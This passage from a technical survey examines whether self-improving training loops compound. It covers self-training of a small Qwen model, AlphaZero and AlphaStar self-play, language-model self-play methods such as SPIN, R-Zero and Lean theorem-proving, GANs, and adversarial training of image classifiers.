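Strozzi (2026), in *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound*, tested these ideas in a small loop with few possible confounders. A version of Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters had to write short programs in a simple language to transform text such as names, dates and email addresses. A script made the tasks by generating random programs and running them on random inputs. For each task, the model saw two examples of inputs and outputs, and its program also had to work on hidden ones. An exact interpreter checked the result, so no stronger model or human judge was involved.

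Strozzi produced the base version by training the model on programs with up to three parts, then gave it two rounds of STaR-style training on its own checked programs. The two test sets had 200 tasks each, with programs of up to three parts in the easier set and up to four in the harder one. The table shows the percentage solved in one run.

| Test set | Model | 8 attempts | 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
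| Easier | Base | 46.0 | 68.0 |
| Easier | After two rounds | 53.0 | 61.5 |
| Harder | Base | 38.0 | 57.5 |
| Harder | After two rounds | 46.0 | 52.5 |

On the easier set, increasing the number of attempts from 8 to 64 added 22 points to the base model's score but only 8.5 to the trained model's. At 64 attempts, the base model also scored higher than the trained model on both sets in all four independent training runs.

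The gains shrank as well. Averaged over the four runs, the score at 8 attempts on the easier set rose by 7.2 points in the first round and 1.9 in the second, a gain ratio of about 0.26. On the harder set, the gains were 5.1 and 2.8 points, a ratio of about 0.55. The first run alone would have been misleading, because Strozzi found that its gains on the harder set rose from 3.2 to 3.9 points, averaged over six ways of dividing the examples.

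This is good evidence of amplification in this loop, but it covers one model, one artificial domain, two self-training rounds and four training runs. Two rounds give only one gain ratio per test set, and 64 attempts may miss some of what either model can do. The loop also had little chance to reach new problems, because it never rewarded exploration or partial success and so could learn only from complete solutions the model already found.

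### New reach and the size of later gains

Strozzi also uses "compounding" for any loop that trains a model to solve problems its base can't solve even with many attempts, whether or not the gains accelerate. But solving new problems in one round is weak evidence of how large the next gain will be. Suppose a loop solves 40 new problems in its first round, 10 in its second and 2 in its third. The model moves further beyond its base each round, but the gain ratio is only about 0.2.

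A loop can also have a gain ratio of 1 without new reach. For example, a model's success rate on the same reachable problems could rise from 10 to 20 to 30 per cent, but these gains must stop by 100 per cent. To keep improving beyond that point on a fixed set of problems, the loop needs new reach, and each advance must make the next one no harder to find.

ProRL shows that training can extend what a model can solve without the gains compounding. The trained model solved some problems that its base model had not, but its gains flattened after about 3,000 training steps, and its mathematics scores fell with further training. In *BroRL*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) restarted the improvement by raising the number of attempts per problem from 16 to 512. They argue that the plateau came from too little exploration, not from a basic limit of reinforcement learning. They may be right, but they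 had to change the training method to get past the plateau, so the new gains are not evidence that the original loop compounds.

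## Self-play in games with fixed rules

A program that plays against itself generates its own training games, and the rules decide who won each one. DeepMind used this loop to build AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go starting from random play, without any human games (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, 2017). Later that year, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues) extended the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) under the name AlphaZero.

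### The AlphaZero cycle

The program has one neural network, which takes a board position and returns a probability for each move (the policy) and an estimate of who will win (the value).

Before each move, the network guides a tree search through possible continuations. AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations per move. At each position in the tree, a simulation follows the move *a* with the highest

*Q*(*a*) + *cP*(*a*)√*N*/(1 + *n*(*a*)).

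*Q*(*a*) is the average value found so far after that move, *P*(*a*) is the network's probability for it, *n*(*a*) is the number of simulations that have tried it, *N* is the sum of *n*(*a*) over all moves, and *c* controls how widely the search explores. When the search reaches a new position, the network estimates its value, and the search includes this estimate in the averages for the moves that led there.

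Suppose the network gives three moves probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 per cent. The search finds that the third leads to better positions and spends 1,200 of its 1,600 simulations on it. Early in a training game, the program plays that move with a probability of 75 per cent. After the game, training shifts the network's probability for the move towards 75 per cent and its value estimate towards the game's result. The updated network guides the search in the next round.

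Search creates the gain in playing strength, and training distills it into the network. The results of finished games correct the value estimates that the search relies on. After 40 days of training, AlphaGo Zero's network had an Elo rating of 3,055 when it played its most probable move without search. This was close to the 3,144 of AlphaGo Fan, the version that had beaten the European champion in 2015 using search on 176 graphics processors. With search, AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185. The network had absorbed a great deal of skill, but the same search still made it much stronger, which is necessary for repeated distillation to keep working.

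Self-play also supplies an automatic curriculum, because the opponent is always about as good as the player. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) explains why training against a much weaker opponent provides almost no signal. Under the Elo model, the effect of a small improvement on the chance *p* of winning is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*). That product is 0.25 against an equal opponent but only about 0.01 against one that the player already beats 99 per cent of the time.

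### When search is guaranteed to help

*Towards Optimal Policy Improvement* (Oren, Vadocz and colleagues, 2026) defines a policy improvement as a new policy that does at least as well as the old one from every position and better from at least one. Suppose we score each move by the expected result of playing it and then following the old policy. If these scores are exact, a standard theorem guarantees improvement when the new policy's average score is at least as high as the old policy's in every position and higher in at least one.

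AlphaZero's scores are estimates, and its search may skip some moves. *Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel* (Danihelka, Guez and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which skipping moves makes play worse. Three moves have values of 0, 0 and 1, and the network gives them probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 per cent, so its average result is 0.2. A search that tries only the two most probable moves misses the good one and gets 0. The paper's method instead chooses which moves to search partly at random, in a way that provably improves the policy if the values are correct. The change helps most when the search is small, and AlphaZero's original method works well with many simulations. *Iterative Gumbel Planning for Continuous Control* (2026) extends the approach to continuous actions, but the guarantee still depends on reliable values.

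Some proofs cover the whole loop. *On Reinforcement Learning for Turn-based Zero-sum Markov Games* (Shah, Somani and colleagues, 2020) proves that a simplified relative of AlphaGo Zero converges to the value of a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither player can improve on alone. This version explores at random and estimates values from similar positions instead of using a neural network. If it takes *d* numbers to describe a position, reaching an error of ε takes roughly ε^−(*d*+4) steps. With ten numbers, halving the error takes about 16,000 times as many steps. The paper's lower bound on the steps any method needs grows about 4,000-fold, so a loop that provably converges can still have severely diminishing returns.

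### How self-play can go in circles

The improvement theorem assumes a fixed opponent. Against an opponent that always plays rock, switching to paper is an improvement. But if each new version trains only against the latest one, the program switches from rock to paper, then to scissors, then back to rock. After three rounds it has made no progress, even though every version won all its games against its predecessor.

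One remedy is fictitious play, in which each new version trains against an even mixture of all the earlier ones. Suppose the first version plays rock, and whenever two replies are equally good, the new version picks the one that the previous version didn't play. Among the first 18 versions, 7 play rock, 5 play paper and 6 play scissors. Against a player who picks one of these versions at random for each game, even the best reply wins, on average, only one more game in 18 than it loses. In two-player zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss, the mixture of all versions converges to a Nash equilibrium. This guarantee doesn't cover the newest version alone, which still plays a single move and loses every game to the move that beats it.

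Balduzzi and colleagues proved that every symmetric two-player zero-sum game of the kind they study is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part. In the transitive part, each player has a rating and the difference in ratings decides the result. In the cyclic part, wins against some opponents are balanced by losses to others. Self-play suits games that are mostly transitive.

The researchers tested the alternatives on Colonel Blotto, in which each player divides ten coins among three areas and whoever wins more areas wins the game. With the same computing budget, ordinary self-play did worst. The best method kept a population of agents and trained the strongest ones against those they already beat or tied with, which produced varied specialists. Self-play slightly outperformed two of the three population methods when the researchers kept all the agents it had produced instead of only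 the last, so much of its weakness in Blotto came from discarding old strategies.

### Why Go and chess mostly avoid the circles

AlphaGo Zero trained against its best recent version, but its developers saw steady progress without the oscillation or forgetting that earlier work had led them to expect. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) offers an explanation by comparing a game to a spinning top, where height is overall skill and width is the number of strategies that beat one another in cycles. The top is wide in the middle and narrow near perfect play, so cycles matter less as players improve.

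Strategies at middle skill levels can form very long cycles. Czarnecki and colleagues proved that Go contains a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies, in which each strategy beats the next and the last beats the first. In their construction, each player first uses stones on its own half of the board to encode an identity number. Both players then look up the two numbers in a fixed table and play so that the listed player wins. The table can contain any pattern of wins, including a long cycle. No sensible player would use these strategies, but the proof shows that the rules alone don't prevent cycling.

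In experiments on small or simplified versions of real games, training against a small population of opponents cycled among strategies. Above a critical population size, it reached the best strategies in almost every case. *JiangJun* (2023) found the same spinning-top shape in over 10,000 human games of xiangqi (Chinese chess), with the most cycling at middle ratings. A program whose search quickly gets it past the middle levels of skill may therefore need few past opponents. This fits AlphaGo Zero's smooth progress but doesn't prove that the shape caused it.

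### The AlphaStar league

StarCraft II, a video game in which players build armies in real time and see only part of the map, has many more opportunities for cycling. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin et al.) describes how AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for playing the game, trained in a league of current and past agents.

The league's main agents played against themselves and past agents, and were matched more often with opponents that tended to beat them. Other agents, called main exploiters, trained only to find weaknesses in the current main agents, while league exploiters looked for weaknesses shared by the whole league. The twelve agents trained for 44 days and produced almost 900 saved players. The final main agents ranked above 99.8 per cent of rated human players.

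A smaller experiment compared ways of choosing opponents. The last column gives each agent's lowest win rate against any of its own past versions, averaged over training.

| Training opponents | Elo | Lowest win rate against past versions |
|---|---|---|
| Latest version only | 1,519 | 46% |
| Even mixture of past versions | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past versions, favouring hard ones | 1,273 | 70% |
| Half latest version, half hard past versions | 1,540 | 71% |

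Agents trained only against their latest version became strong but could no longer beat some old opponents. Training against an even mixture of versions prevented most of this but slowed learning. Training against both the latest version and difficult past ones avoided both problems.

AlphaStar depended much more on people than AlphaGo Zero did. It first learned to imitate human games, and later training penalised large departures from human play. In a small experiment, the version without human data had an Elo rating of 149, compared with 603 for the strongest built-in bot tested. Learning without human examples is hard because a player that has mastered ground units does worse at first when it tries aircraft, and random exploration is very unlikely to find the thousands of steps needed to use them well.

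### More rounds or more computation

Self-play produces very large gains early in training. AlphaGo Zero overtook AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol, after 36 hours, and after 72 hours it beat that version 100 games to 0. AlphaZero overtook the chess program Stockfish after four hours and Elmo, the leading shogi program, in less than two.

Those times required a huge amount of computation. AlphaZero used 5,000 of Google's specialised chips to generate games and another 64 to train the network. Its gains also shrank as training continued. The first 300,000 training steps took it from random moves to the level of Stockfish, a world-champion program. After 700,000 steps, it won their match with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses, a lead of about 100 Elo points. Draws narrow rating gaps in chess, but in shogi AlphaZero's lead was still only about 400 points 590,000 steps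 after it caught up with its opponent.

AlphaGo Zero's strongest version used a network twice as deep as the first version's and generated 29 million games instead of 4.9 million. If doubling the depth doubled the computation needed for each evaluation, this took about twelve times as much computation. It beat AlphaGo Master, a version that had started from human games, by 89 games to 11. But the network's size and the length of training changed together, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed. Better network design also helped. When the researchers trained different designs on the same self-play games, two changes added about 600 Elo points each, without further rounds of self-play.

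Smaller games allow cleaner comparisons. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) trained about 200 AlphaZero-style models on Hex, in which players race to connect opposite sides of a board. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (Neumann and Gros, 2022) did similar experiments with Connect Four and Pentago, two games about lining up pieces.

| Tenfold increase in | Game | Elo gain | Chance of beating the smaller model |
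|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute, at the best network size | Hex | 500 | 95% |
| Training compute, at the best network size | Connect Four, Pentago | 220 | 78% |
| Network size, with ample training | Connect Four, Pentago | 350 | 88% |

(The table converts the reported trends, which hold only below perfect play.)

Self-play eventually stopped improving networks of a fixed size. Jones found that performance in each run rose slowly, then quickly, then levelled off. Neumann and Gros found that each network's rating approached a limit as training continued, and that larger networks had higher limits.

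Whether this loop appears to compound also depends on the scale used to measure it. Suppose every round uses the same amount of compute and developers always choose the best network size for the total so far. In Hex, playing strength would then rise by 500 Elo points between the first round and the tenth, and by another 500 between the tenth and the hundredth. Measured by the odds of winning, each round's gain would be slightly larger than the last, because the odds grow faster than total compute. These growing gains could look like compounding, but they require ever larger networks. With a fixed network, the loop saturates on both scales.

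Extra search during play can partly replace extra training. Jones found that a Hex program trained with ten times as much compute needed only about a fifteenth as much search to play at the same strength.

### Where the gains end

In simple games, programs have already reached the final ceiling, which is perfect play. Jones's best Hex models matched a perfect player on boards up to 9 × 9, and training one for the 9 × 9 board took under three hours on a single graphics card. Each extra row and column multiplied the minimum compute needed for perfect play by about seven. If that trend continued, a 13 × 13 board would take about 2,400 times as much compute as a 9 × 9 one. For full-sized chess and Go, nobody knows how far the best programs are from perfect play.

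A program may also stop improving because some positions never come up in its training games, which concentrate on positions that the current policy reaches. *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) notes that search helps only where the value estimates are accurate enough. AlphaGo Zero's developers added randomness to its opening moves and search to widen the range of positions. It still learned ladders, simple capturing sequences that humans learn early, only late in training. Much stronger programs can also have gaps, and researchers have since found ways to beat superhuman Go programs reliably.

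A rising rating can also be misleading. If each new version wins 75 per cent of its games against the last, a rating based only on those matches rises by about 200 points every round, even if the versions are cycling through the same strategies. AlphaGo Zero's developers included human matches in the final rating calculation because the ratings would otherwise have been unrealistically high. Jones used a better reference point, setting the rating of perfect play to zero.

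### A nearly closed loop with a narrow skill

Self-play depends less on growing outside inputs than the training loops in earlier sections do. It needs no stronger teacher. People supply the rules, network design, search method and computing power, but the loop can keep producing useful new games even if these stay fixed. The player can therefore improve for a long time, until the network or the range of positions limits it, or it reaches perfect play.

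The skill doesn't transfer beyond the game because the network learns only about that game's positions, moves and results. DeepMind used the same algorithm for chess, shogi and Go but trained a separate network for each. As *Learning to Play* (2026) points out, a network trained for chess can't play Go well. Few tasks outside games have both an exact simulator, where a program can try millions of actions, and a rule that always determines whether it succeeded.

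Playing better also doesn't improve the learning method. A stronger Go program generates better training games, but it can't design a better network or search algorithm. People did that work after AlphaZero. Danihelka and colleagues describe how independent developers built Leela Chess Zero, which won a leading computer chess championship in 2019, and how DeepMind built MuZero, which learned a model of each game's rules from experience. In 2026, Oren and colleagues introduced an update that gives less weight to uncertain value estimates, which improved overall results in tests that included chess and 9 × 9 Go.

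## Self-play in language models

Most language tasks have no fixed rules like those of Go, so the problems and the judgments of the answers must come from somewhere else. One kind of self-play takes both from a fixed set of reference answers. Another has one copy of a model write problems for a second copy to solve. Formal mathematics comes closest to AlphaZero's conditions, because a proof checker can verify proofs exactly and the supply of statements to prove is unlimited.

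### Imitating reference answers

Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, introduced a method called SPIN. It starts with a set of prompts and a good answer to each. In every round, the current model writes its own answers, and training produces a new model that favours the reference answers over the old model's. The loss for one prompt is log(1 + e^−*t*), where

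*t* = λ[log(*p*_new(*y*)/*p*_old(*y*)) − log(*p*_new(*y*′)/*p*_old(*y*′))].

Here *y* is the reference answer, *y*′ is the old model's answer, and a larger λ makes each round's change smaller. If training finds the best possible update, the new probability of each answer is proportional to

*p*_old × (*p*_ref/*p*_old)^(1/λ),

where *p*_ref is how often the answer occurs in the reference data.

Suppose the reference data answer a question briefly 80 per cent of the time and at length 20 per cent of the time, and the model gives each kind of answer half the time. With λ = 2, the model's share of brief answers rises from 50 to 67, 74 and 77 per cent over three rounds. At 80 per cent, *p*_ref/*p*_old equals 1 for both kinds of answer, so the update changes nothing. The reference distribution is therefore the loop's fixed point, even if better answers exist.

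*Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats SPIN as a form of adversarial imitation, in which one player learns a score that separates the reference answers from the model's, and the other learns to write answers that score well. In SPIN, a single network plays both parts. The paper proves that if λ is at least 1 and each update is exact, every round multiplies the remaining Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how much two distributions differ) between the model and the reference data by at most 1 − 1/λ. With λ = 2, the divergence at least halves every round.

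Chen and colleagues ran four rounds on a 7-billion-parameter model with 50,000 prompts, and its average over six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 63.2. The measured gains also shrank, from 2.7 points in the first round to 1.3 in the second and about 1.0 in the last two together. Repeating the loop did help, since training for longer on the first round's data didn't match the second round's result. The researchers acknowledge that a fixed target limits how much the model can improve. They describe the target as human data, but an OpenAI model had produced the conversations they used, so some of the gain was probably distillation from that model.

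SPIN may also add little to ordinary training. When Li and colleagues applied it to Qwen3-4B, the average score on four benchmarks rose from 63.2 to 64.8 in three rounds, while ordinary fine-tuning on the same reference answers reached 64.9. Their variant, SPIF, did better, with gains of 2.4, 0.7 and 0.4 points. In a six-round test, SPIF's scores levelled off after the third round.

### Writing problems as well as solving them

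A model that writes its own problems has no fixed set of answers to converge to, but its training has to encourage useful problems. Most systems do this by rewarding the proposer for problems that the solver gets right only some of the time.

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trains a single model to propose and solve puzzles about short Python programs. The solver must predict a program's output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits some examples. Running the code checks the answer, so people supply neither problems nor solutions. The proposer's reward is zero if the solver always succeeds or always fails, and otherwise 1 minus the success rate. For example, the reward is 0.9 for a puzzle the solver gets right once in ten attempts, compared with 0.1 for one it gets right nine times.

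This training raised a 7B coding model's average on coding and mathematics benchmarks from 40.2 to 50.4. Most of the gain was in mathematics, which the puzzles didn't directly cover. A 3B model gained 5.7 points and a 14B model gained 13.2. On tasks like the training puzzles, the 3B model seemed to plateau after about 200 training steps, while the larger ones kept improving.

Larger models gained more, so a better model seems to learn more from the loop. This doesn't establish that gains compound, because the loop doesn't make a model larger, and comparing sizes can't show how one round's gain affects the next. The tests also allowed only one answer per problem, so they can't distinguish amplification from an ability to solve new problems.

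R-Zero extends the idea to ordinary mathematics questions, where no program can supply the answer. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, trained two copies of a model, a Challenger that writes questions and a Solver that answers each one ten times. The Solver's most common answer serves as the correct one. If a share *p* of the answers agree with it, the Challenger's reward is

1 − 2|*p* − ½|,

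minus a penalty for questions worded like others in the same batch. The reward is highest when half the answers agree. The Solver then trains on questions where between three and seven of the ten answers agreed.

R-Zero justifies the 50 per cent target with a result that a model's potential to learn from a problem is at least proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the model's chance of answering correctly. This expression peaks when *p* is one half, as it is for evenly matched opponents in games. But R-Zero can measure only how often the model's answers agree.

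The table shows four rounds with Qwen3-4B. The last column is the share of majority answers that were correct, as judged by Google's Gemini.

| Round | Average mathematics score | Majority answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 42.6 | |
| 1 | 48.1 | 71.0% |
| 2 | 48.4 | 56.2% |
| 3 | 49.1 | 48.8% |
| 4 | 46.5 | 42.2% |

The first round provided more than four-fifths of the total gain, and the fourth reversed part of it. In a later test by another group, the score had fallen to 42.9 by the fifth round, close to its starting level. Training the Challenger also mattered less than one would expect from the design. With an 8B model, using questions from an untrained Challenger produced more than half of the full method's gain.

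### Why the gains stop or reverse

The reward can favour questions that the Solver misunderstands. Suppose the Solver gives the right answer to a question 40 per cent of the time and the same wrong answer 50 per cent of the time. The Challenger earns the maximum reward, the wrong answer becomes the label, and training makes the Solver give it more often. This happens more often as the questions get harder. By the fourth round, most of the labels in R-Zero were wrong.

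Results were worse when the two roles shared one network. The score peaked at 47.3 after one round and fell to 43.9 by the fourth, and the labels were less accurate throughout. Huang and colleagues suggest that a model is overconfident about questions it wrote.

Wrong labels explain only part of the decline. A 0.6B model began to decline after a round in which 71 per cent of its labels were correct, while the 4B model still improved when only 49 per cent were correct. Huang and colleagues suspect that a loss of variety, as in model collapse, also contributes.

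Li, He and colleagues (2026) report in *R-Diverse* that GPT-4o judged 71 per cent of R-Zero's new questions to be repeats of earlier ones at first, and 84 per cent in later rounds. R-Zero's repetition penalty missed these because it compared only the wording of questions within a batch. A question about the heads and legs of chickens and rabbits can become one about cars and wheels without requiring any new reasoning.

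R-Diverse keeps a record of earlier questions, has another model translate each question into a short program, and penalises the Challenger when the programs are too similar. It also mixes old questions into the Solver's training. With Qwen3-4B, the average mathematics score rose from 42.6 to 50.7 in three rounds and to 52.6 in five. The decline disappeared, but the average gain per round fell from 2.7 points in the first three rounds to about 1.0 in the last two. More than half of the questions still repeated earlier ones.

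The method also uses two outside models, one to write the programs and another to compare them. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play*, a September 2026 paper on optimisation problems, describes similar safeguards. Its system, OPT-Zero, removes duplicates, keeps only problems that the solver gets right some of the time, and draws a fifth of each training set from a store of earlier problems.

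The questions can stop getting harder even when the reward works as intended. The Challenger is rewarded for questions that the current Solver answers correctly about half the time, so difficulty can rise only as fast as the Solver improves. In R-Diverse, the original base model answered 47.5 per cent of the first round's questions correctly and still answered 39 per cent of the fifth round's. In R-Zero, the figures for the first three rounds were 48.0, 52.5 and 44.0 per cent, which show no clear trend given only 200 questions per round.

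### Bringing in outside documents

One remedy is to base the problems on documents the model didn't write, as *SPICE* (2025) does. Using this method, Qwen3-4B averaged 43.9 per cent with the documents and 40.7 per cent without them. Later versions of the proposer also wrote harder questions, which reduced a fixed solver's success rate from 55 to 35 per cent.

*Dr. Zero* (2026) applies the proposer–solver design to agents that search for information. It reports that these agents match or beat strong agents trained on human-selected questions and answers. It attributes the weaker results of earlier methods on open-domain questions to a lack of diverse data and access to tools.

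Neither method needs people to write training questions, but both still depend on a collection of information that people wrote. If that collection stays fixed, the loop can remain closed in this report's sense, but the proposer may eventually run out of useful material. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) argues that self-play stagnates unless the amount of information a model can learn from keeps rising. It proposes remedies including increasing the system's capacity and seeking new information. Both would normally require more outside input, so the loop would no longer be closed.

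### Self-play with a proof checker

Lean is a programming language for mathematical statements and proofs, and its checker accepts a proof only if every step is valid. A proposer can therefore write any number of statements without the labelling errors that damaged R-Zero.

Self-play Theorem Prover (STP), which Kefan Dong and Tengyu Ma introduced in 2025, uses statements it has already proved as starting points for new ones. AlphaProof, the Google DeepMind system that solved three of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, can train on variations of a hard problem before trying it again. A fixed version of Google's Gemini writes the variations, so only the solver improves.

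*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) compared these approaches in a much longer experiment. A 7B model was given 3,323 problems, ranging from school to undergraduate mathematics, and made eight attempts at each problem per round for about 200 rounds. For every unsolved problem, a proposer wrote an easier, related one. A third copy of the model, called the Guide, scored the new problem for relevance and clarity.

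The proposer's reward is the Guide's score multiplied by a difficulty score. The difficulty score is zero if the solver never succeeds or if the problem is among the easiest 30 per cent in the batch. Otherwise, it is 1 minus the success rate. A problem solved in two of eight attempts would usually have a difficulty score of 0.75, but the reward is still zero if the Guide's score is zero.

Ordinary reinforcement learning on the original problems left 1,346 of them unsolved after 4 million attempts. The new method, SGS, solved almost 10 per cent of those after 8 million attempts, including attempts at the invented problems. It overtook STP after about 1 million attempts, and after 6.3 million it had solved more of the original problems than a 671B-parameter model from the same family.

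That last comparison is less impressive than it sounds, because the large model had only four attempts at each problem while the small one had eight per round. The main measure also counts any training problem solved at least once, so it doesn't measure performance on new problems. But the share solved within a single round's eight attempts also rose steadily, so the result wasn't just due to more attempts.

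Bailey and colleagues fitted a curve to the results and estimated that SGS would eventually solve 67.1 per cent of the problems, 7 per cent more than reinforcement learning alone. The formula assumes that progress levels off, so the fit can be used to estimate the final solve rate but not to test whether progress levels off at all.

The loop also depends on the solver keeping some variety in its answers. Under one common training method, the solver became so predictable that it nearly always solved a given problem or nearly always failed. The proposer gets no reward for either kind of problem, so it stopped learning, and training with self-play did no better than the same method without it.

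### Which statements are worth proving

A proof checker can confirm that a statement is true, but not that proving it will improve the model in a useful way. A model can prove endless true statements that don't help it solve the problems it is being trained for, whereas in Go, every game is practice for the task itself.

To test how much this matters, Bailey and colleagues hid the unsolved problems from the proposer and stopped using the Guide's score. The proposer still wrote many problems of suitable difficulty, but a model trained on them solved no more of the original problems than one trained with ordinary reinforcement learning.

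When only the Guide was removed, the proposer earned its reward in another way, by writing long statements that joined many claims with "or", which made them hard to prove but not useful. These made up over 80 per cent of its output late in training, compared with less than 10 per cent of the original problems. The solver had more problems to learn from but solved fewer of the original ones. A fixed proposer, as in AlphaProof, avoided this drift but did even worse, because the solver soon mastered the kinds of problems the proposer wrote.

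The Guide's benefit was modest. Without it, the estimated ceiling was 65.5 per cent instead of 67.1, and the estimates varied by about 1.1 per cent. Aiming at specific unsolved problems probably mattered more, and those targets came from outside the loop. The Guide's standards also came from outside, since the researchers looked for flaws in the invented problems during a long trial run and rewrote the Guide's instructions to penalise them. They expect that a fixed Guide will not be enough for the hardest problems, because the most useful intermediate problems will change as the solver improves.

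Other systems show that producing statements is easier than judging their worth. *LeanConjecturer* (Onda, Kasaura and colleagues, 2025) generated 12,289 conjectures from 40 files of Lean's mathematics library. Of these, 3,776 were valid and "non-trivial", meaning only that one standard automatic method couldn't prove them. *Discovering New Theorems via LLMs with In-Context Proof Learning in Lean* (2025) reports a loop that rediscovered a research-level theorem, but notes that the statements involved were relatively natural to conjecture.

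Theory hasn't removed the difficulty either. *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (2026) represents theorems as points in a network and links pairs that any prover in a given class would find almost equally hard. A proposer could then move outwards from theorems the model can already prove. But the framework assumes an efficient way to find a theorem's neighbours, and linking theorems by difficulty doesn't establish that they are worth proving.

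## Adversarial training

In adversarial training, one system, the attacker, searches for inputs that make a second system fail. Developers train the second system on those failures, and the two steps repeat. The attacker may be a neural network, a mathematical search or a program that designs new tasks.

A defender that resists every attack used in its training may have become more capable in general, or it may only have lost one weakness. Telling which requires testing it on ordinary tasks and against attacks that were not used in training.

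### Generative adversarial networks

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, set two networks against each other. A generator *G* turns random numbers *z* into, for example, images. A discriminator *D* sees both real and generated images and estimates the probability that each one is real. The two networks compete over a single quantity, which the discriminator tries to raise and the generator tries to lower:

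E[log *D*(*x*)] + E[log(1 − *D*(*G*(*z*)))].

Here *x* is a real image and E means the average. For any given image, the discriminator's best estimate is

*D*\*(*x*) = *p*_data(*x*)/(*p*_data(*x*) + *p*_g(*x*)),

where *p*_data and *p*_g are the image's probabilities under the real data and the generator. If some kind of image makes up 6 per cent of the real data and 2 per cent of the generator's output, the best estimate is 75 per cent.

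Putting this discriminator back into the objective leaves the generator with

−log 4 + 2 × JSD(*p*_data, *p*_g)

to minimise. JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ, which is zero only when they are identical. The generator's best possible result is therefore an exact copy of the data distribution, at which point the discriminator answers one half for every image. As with SPIN in the previous section, the training data set a ceiling by design.

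Goodfellow and colleagues also proved that the process converges to this copy, but under strong assumptions. The discriminator must reach its best response in every round, and the updates must act directly on the generator's probabilities instead of on a network's weights. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that with real neural networks, alternating updates can cycle or stop at points that may not be equilibria.

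A very small game shows how this happens. One player chooses *x* to make the product *xy* small, and the other chooses *y* to make it large. The equilibrium is at *x* = *y* = 0. If both players take gradient steps of size 0.1 at the same time, *x* becomes *x* − 0.1*y* and *y* becomes *y* + 0.1*x*. The squared distance from the equilibrium is then

(*x* − 0.1*y*)² + (*y* + 0.1*x*)² = 1.01(*x*² + *y*²).

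After 100 steps, the squared distance has grown by a factor of 1.01¹⁰⁰, or about 2.7, so the players are about 64 per cent further from the equilibrium than when they started. Each player moves in the direction that helps it against the other's current choice, yet they spiral outwards. Taking ten times as many steps, each a tenth as large, reduces the drift to about 5 per cent. If the players take turns instead, the drift stops, but they circle the equilibrium forever.

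The generator's output can also lose variety. If the generator trains too long without an update to the discriminator, it may learn to turn many different random inputs into the same convincing image. Goodfellow and colleagues warned of this in 2014 and recommended keeping the two networks' training synchronized.

### Training on worst-case images

An image classifier that is almost always right on ordinary photographs can fail when an attacker changes each pixel by an amount too small for most people to notice. The standard defence is to train on the most harmful change within a fixed limit. Training looks for the weights θ that minimise

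E[max *L*(*f*_θ(*x* + δ), *y*)],

where *f*_θ is the classifier, *y* is the correct label and *L* is the error. The maximum is over every allowed change δ to the image *x*. In the most common test, no pixel value may change by more than 8/255, about 3 per cent of the full range. Searching for a harmful change usually takes ten steps per image, which makes each training iteration about nine times as expensive as an ordinary one.

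Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured how far this method scales. They used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories on which ordinary classifiers are nearly perfect, and fitted their results to formulas such as

loss = *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β + *E*,

where *N* is the number of weights and *D* is the number of training images. Larger networks and more images shrink the first two terms, but *E* remains.

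Bartoldson and colleagues' best model classified 73.7 per cent of attacked images correctly, compared with a previous record of about 71 per cent. It trained on 300 million synthetic images from other models and used over 10²¹ arithmetic operations. In their fitted curve, accuracy rises slowly with compute and levels off near 90 per cent. They estimate that reaching human performance with existing methods would take about 10³⁰ operations, up to a billion times as many as their best model used.

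Part of that ceiling comes from the test, because an attack can alter a small image so much that the original label no longer fits. Three of the researchers and GPT-4 reviewed the 2,629 attacked images that had fooled the best model, and the team used these reviews to class 727 as invalid. Without those images, the model's score rises to 79.5 per cent. The team also estimated that people would score about 90 per cent on the full test, close to the predicted plateau. This agreement is suggestive at most, because there were only three human judges, all from the research team.

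Two later results are only slightly higher. Wu, Song and colleagues reached 75.0 per cent with a different network design in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*. Of that, 2.8 points came from training their larger network for five times as long. The MeanSparse method scored 75.3 per cent on the standard attacks, but RobustBench, the public leaderboard for these defences, lists it at 73.1 per cent because an attack adapted to the method succeeded more often.

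Robustness also lowers accuracy on unaltered images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 184 robust classifiers with normally trained networks of the same or a similar design. On average, the robust ones were 3.5 to 17.5 points less accurate on these images, depending on the dataset and attack type. About half of the comparisons used a similar design because no figure existed for the exact one, but exact matches alone gave a comparable range of 4.0 to 14.0 points.

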